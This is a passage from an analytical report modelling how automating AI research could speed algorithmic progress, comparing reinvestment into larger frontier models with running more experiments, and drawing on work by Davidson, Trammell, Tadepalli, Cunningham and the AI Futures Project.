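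### The assumptions that matter most

The elasticity σ matters most. The table shows the pace of algorithmic progress after the same hundredfold increase in labor, with κ still at 0.5:

| σ | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.71 | 24.5 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 34.7 | 30.3 | 27.9 |

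If the laboratory puts the whole gain into its frontier model, it loses less than a third of its pace when σ is 2, because it can mostly do without extra experiments, and almost nine-tenths when σ is 0.5. Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. In that range, the laboratory would lose between two-thirds and four-fifths of its pace.

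κ has no effect when θ is 1, because the gain then never reaches the experiments. When θ is 0 and σ is 0.5, the pace is 6 times today's if κ is 0.25, 18 times if it is 0.5 and 100 times if it is 1. κ could be as high as 1 if a laboratory got all its extra labor by running more copies of the same AI system on the same chips, because labor would then grow in proportion to efficiency. κ also depends on how long the researchers have been at work, because a hundred times as much labor yields more in a year than in a week.

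Nobody has measured κ or θ. To measure κ, a laboratory would have to vary its research labor while holding its compute fixed, and track how much its methods improved. Existing estimates of how progress responds to research are a poor substitute, partly because some measure labor by counting the people who have published papers in a field, as Chan and colleagues point out.

The model also assumes that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the frontier run (b = 1). If they need to grow only half as fast, a laboratory with θ at 1 can run as many useful experiments as one with θ at 0.5 in the first table, and its pace is 6.1 rather than 2.0. If they don't need to grow at all, the pace is 18.2 however large the frontier run is.

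Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which the model counts separately from the compute for experiments. Suppose the laboratory has to give up half its experiment compute to run these researchers. With θ at 0, its pace falls from 18.2 to 9.5. With θ at 1, its pace falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so the laboratory is no faster than it was before it automated its research.

Finally, the model treats all the labor as useful at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the number of researchers who can work on a problem at the same time is always limited. They have to find plans that don't duplicate each other, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Experiments also contain steps that must happen in order, so adding chips lets more experiments run at once but doesn't shorten any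 of them. If only a tenth of the new labor were useful, L would be 10 instead of 100. The pace would fall from 18.2 to 4.8 with θ at 0, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 with θ at 1, where experiments are already the main limit.

Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so a hundred of them may all overlook the same idea.

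### When faster research improves the researchers

The small model covers a single increase in labor. Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly repeated gains could compound if AI systems did all the research and shortages of compute and data never slowed it.

In the model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ is the return to more research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

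Reinvestment changes this result a great deal if experiments and labor are complements. Once experiments are the scarce input, research effort grows only as fast as their number, A^(1−θ), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ(1−θ)−β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if

θ < 1 − β/λ

With Chan and colleagues' values, the limit is 0.28. At θ = 0.2, progress still accelerates, but a tenfold increase in speed takes about four and a half years instead of 17 months. At θ = 0.5, progress slows. These figures assume that estimates of λ and β made mainly from data on labor also apply when labor and experiments grow together.

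### The objection that larger models make better researchers

A laboratory that puts efficiency gains into its frontier model gets a more capable model, which does better research. This report has so far counted those gains as a loss to research. Whitfill and Wu note that if an AI system's intelligence keeps rising with the effective compute of its training, explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency also means explosive growth in intelligence. Their main equations include the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence.

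More researchers may be a poor substitute for better ones. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A model that measures only the quantity of labor implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

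Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its typical one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they conflict with the small model at θ = 1, where additional labor can at most double the pace.

The conflict disappears if better researchers get more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), separates automated coding from research taste. Automated coding lets a laboratory carry out its experiments faster, but it helps less as compute for experiments runs short. Research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results, raises the value of each experiment. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone are usually enough to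 make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last.

The small model can include this. Suppose that each 1% rise in the frontier run's effective compute makes each experiment τ% more informative. The useful number of experiments is then K × a^(1−θ+τθ). For a laboratory that puts the whole gain into its frontier model (θ = 1), the results are:

| τ | Useful experiments | Pace |
|---|---|---|
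| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 18.2 |

If τ is 1, a better model exactly makes up for the experiments the laboratory gave up to train it. If τ is above 1, research goes faster when the laboratory reinvests in scale. If capability only adds to the quantity of labor, L, a better model hardly changes the pace of research. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 while E stays at 1 increases the pace from 1.98 to 2.00.

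The objection is therefore serious, but its strength depends on τ, which has also not been measured. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over people in *TasteVal* carried over to large experiments, it would raise the pace at θ = 1 from 2.0 to 4.5. A better test would measure how judgment varies with effective training compute across successive AI models.

### Faster algorithmic progress and faster capability growth

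If θ is 0, the laboratory's algorithms improve quickly but its best model becomes no more capable.

To compare the two kinds of progress, take the growth of the frontier run's effective compute as a rough measure of capability growth. The part that comes from better methods is θ times the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose the laboratory puts its whole gain into scale today, so that both rates start at 1. With a hundred times the labor, and leaving out any effect of capability on experiments (τ = 0), the results are:

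| θ | Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth of frontier capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

Frontier capability grows fastest when θ is a little below 0.5. A laboratory that reinvests less than this makes too little use of its discoveries, and one that reinvests more makes too few discoveries. If a laboratory kept its frontier model the same size for months and then enlarged it, capability would stand still and then jump, so an outside observer who tracked only released models could miss the acceleration.

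Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to distinguish the two. AI systems may become much better at narrow tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making training code run faster, without improving as much at the work that most of the economy needs. The same can happen within AI research. Suppose a training method has two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Total cost falls quickly at first, but progress stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room to improve. If a piece of low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

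### A fixed stock of chips over months, new chips over years

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months, because new chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Over several years, however, revenue from better models can pay for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues include reinvestment in their model as an economic feedback loop, which can operate within one company without visibly affecting national output. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors fund most of the companies' spending. For now, the strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on whether better models lead investors to provide more capital.

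Suppose the laboratory's compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold in a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's supply of AI chips. If θ is 1 and the laboratory uses none of the new chips to enlarge its frontier run, its pace rises from 2.0 to 6.4 times today's. That is slightly more than it would gain by lowering θ to 0.5 with its old chips. If it instead enlarges the frontier run 3.3-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change and the pace stays at 2.0.

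The revenue from larger frontier runs gives laboratories a reason to reinvest in scale that a model that assumes a fixed supply of chips leaves out. If a 1% rise in the frontier run's effective compute eventually brings in enough money for 1% more experiment compute, the laboratory recovers all the experiments it gave up, but only after the new chips arrive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of feedback in a model of the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better technology in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time. This can happen even if software improvements alone don't overcome a shortage of chips.

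The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip research and production out of its model because they take longer than software research, but co-author Eli Lifland thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. He also expects labs with abundant labor to shift towards research that needs less compute. For both reasons, he expects somewhat faster progress than the model predicts.

### Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point

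Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more human labor or training compute. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in effort has gone with a 1% increase in efficiency. The return is 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** As before, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
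- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the percentage by which effort rises for each additional point.

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. Since the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research effort. A 4.5-point increase does this if each point makes research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

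Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive in a period when the best Claude models gained about 16 points. Spread evenly, that is an observed gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise effort by a factor of only 1.48. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also expect the effect per point to be rising, so progress could cross the threshold later.

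This calculation includes experiments as one input to research effort. It holds training compute fixed and turns every efficiency gain into a more capable model, so it already assumes full reinvestment (θ = 1). It doesn't account for experiments requiring more compute as models improve, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that capability could have less effect on research if experiments become scarce.

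To see what a different choice would do, suppose experiments have a weight of 0.7 in research effort and labor 0.3, in line with the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai. The laboratory then doubles its algorithmic efficiency:

- If it trains a more capable model, labor becomes 1.48 times as productive and research effort rises by about 12%.
- If it keeps its frontier model at the same capability and runs twice as many near-frontier experiments, effort rises by about 62%.

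The more capable model would be better for research only if it raised total effort by more than about 11% per point. The reported 9% gain is in engineers' own work, which is only one part of research effort. On these figures, a laboratory would do more research by keeping its frontier capability fixed, at least until better research taste or higher revenue made up the difference. Effort less than doubles in both cases. It would exactly double, and so reach the threshold, if AI systems did all the thinking and the laboratory could also run twice as many of them.

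### Tadepalli's simulations and the missing experiments

Tadepalli asks the same question with a model in which people still have to do some research tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. The remaining human tasks hold back research if capability is too low, and the laboratory spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks if efficiency is too low.

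He calculates the return on efficiency research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labor. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and labor about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logs, which gives a return of 1.07. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI labor.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth that an earlier study attributes to better algorithms rather than more compute. The resulting return is 3.45.

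Both central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, 49% produced an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely limit. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments are a strong complement to thinking, an explosion also requires the supply of near-frontier experiments to grow fast enough.

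As a rough extension, suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI labor at the same rate. If a lab puts a share θ of the gain into its frontier model, its experiment return is 1.07 × (1−θ), which is above 1 only if θ is below about 0.07. With θ at 0.5, an explosion would require an efficiency return above 2, which occurs in only about 8% of simulations, based on Tadepalli's published range. With θ at 1, no simulation could produce an explosion on fixed chips.

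The share of tasks AI can do grows only if models become more capable, so freezing the frontier doesn't solve the problem. If capability gains are proportional to θ, the capability return is 3.45 × θ, which is above 1 only if θ is at least 0.29. At the central estimates, no value of θ meets both conditions. To automate the remaining human tasks fast enough, a laboratory would have to reinvest so much that it could run too few experiments.

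The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency is growing. If it grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the experiment return is 2.7 × (1−θ), and any θ between 0.29 and 0.63 meets both conditions. The conflict also disappears if useful experiments don't have to grow with the frontier run, or if AI can do every research task before the laboratory freezes its frontier. In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.
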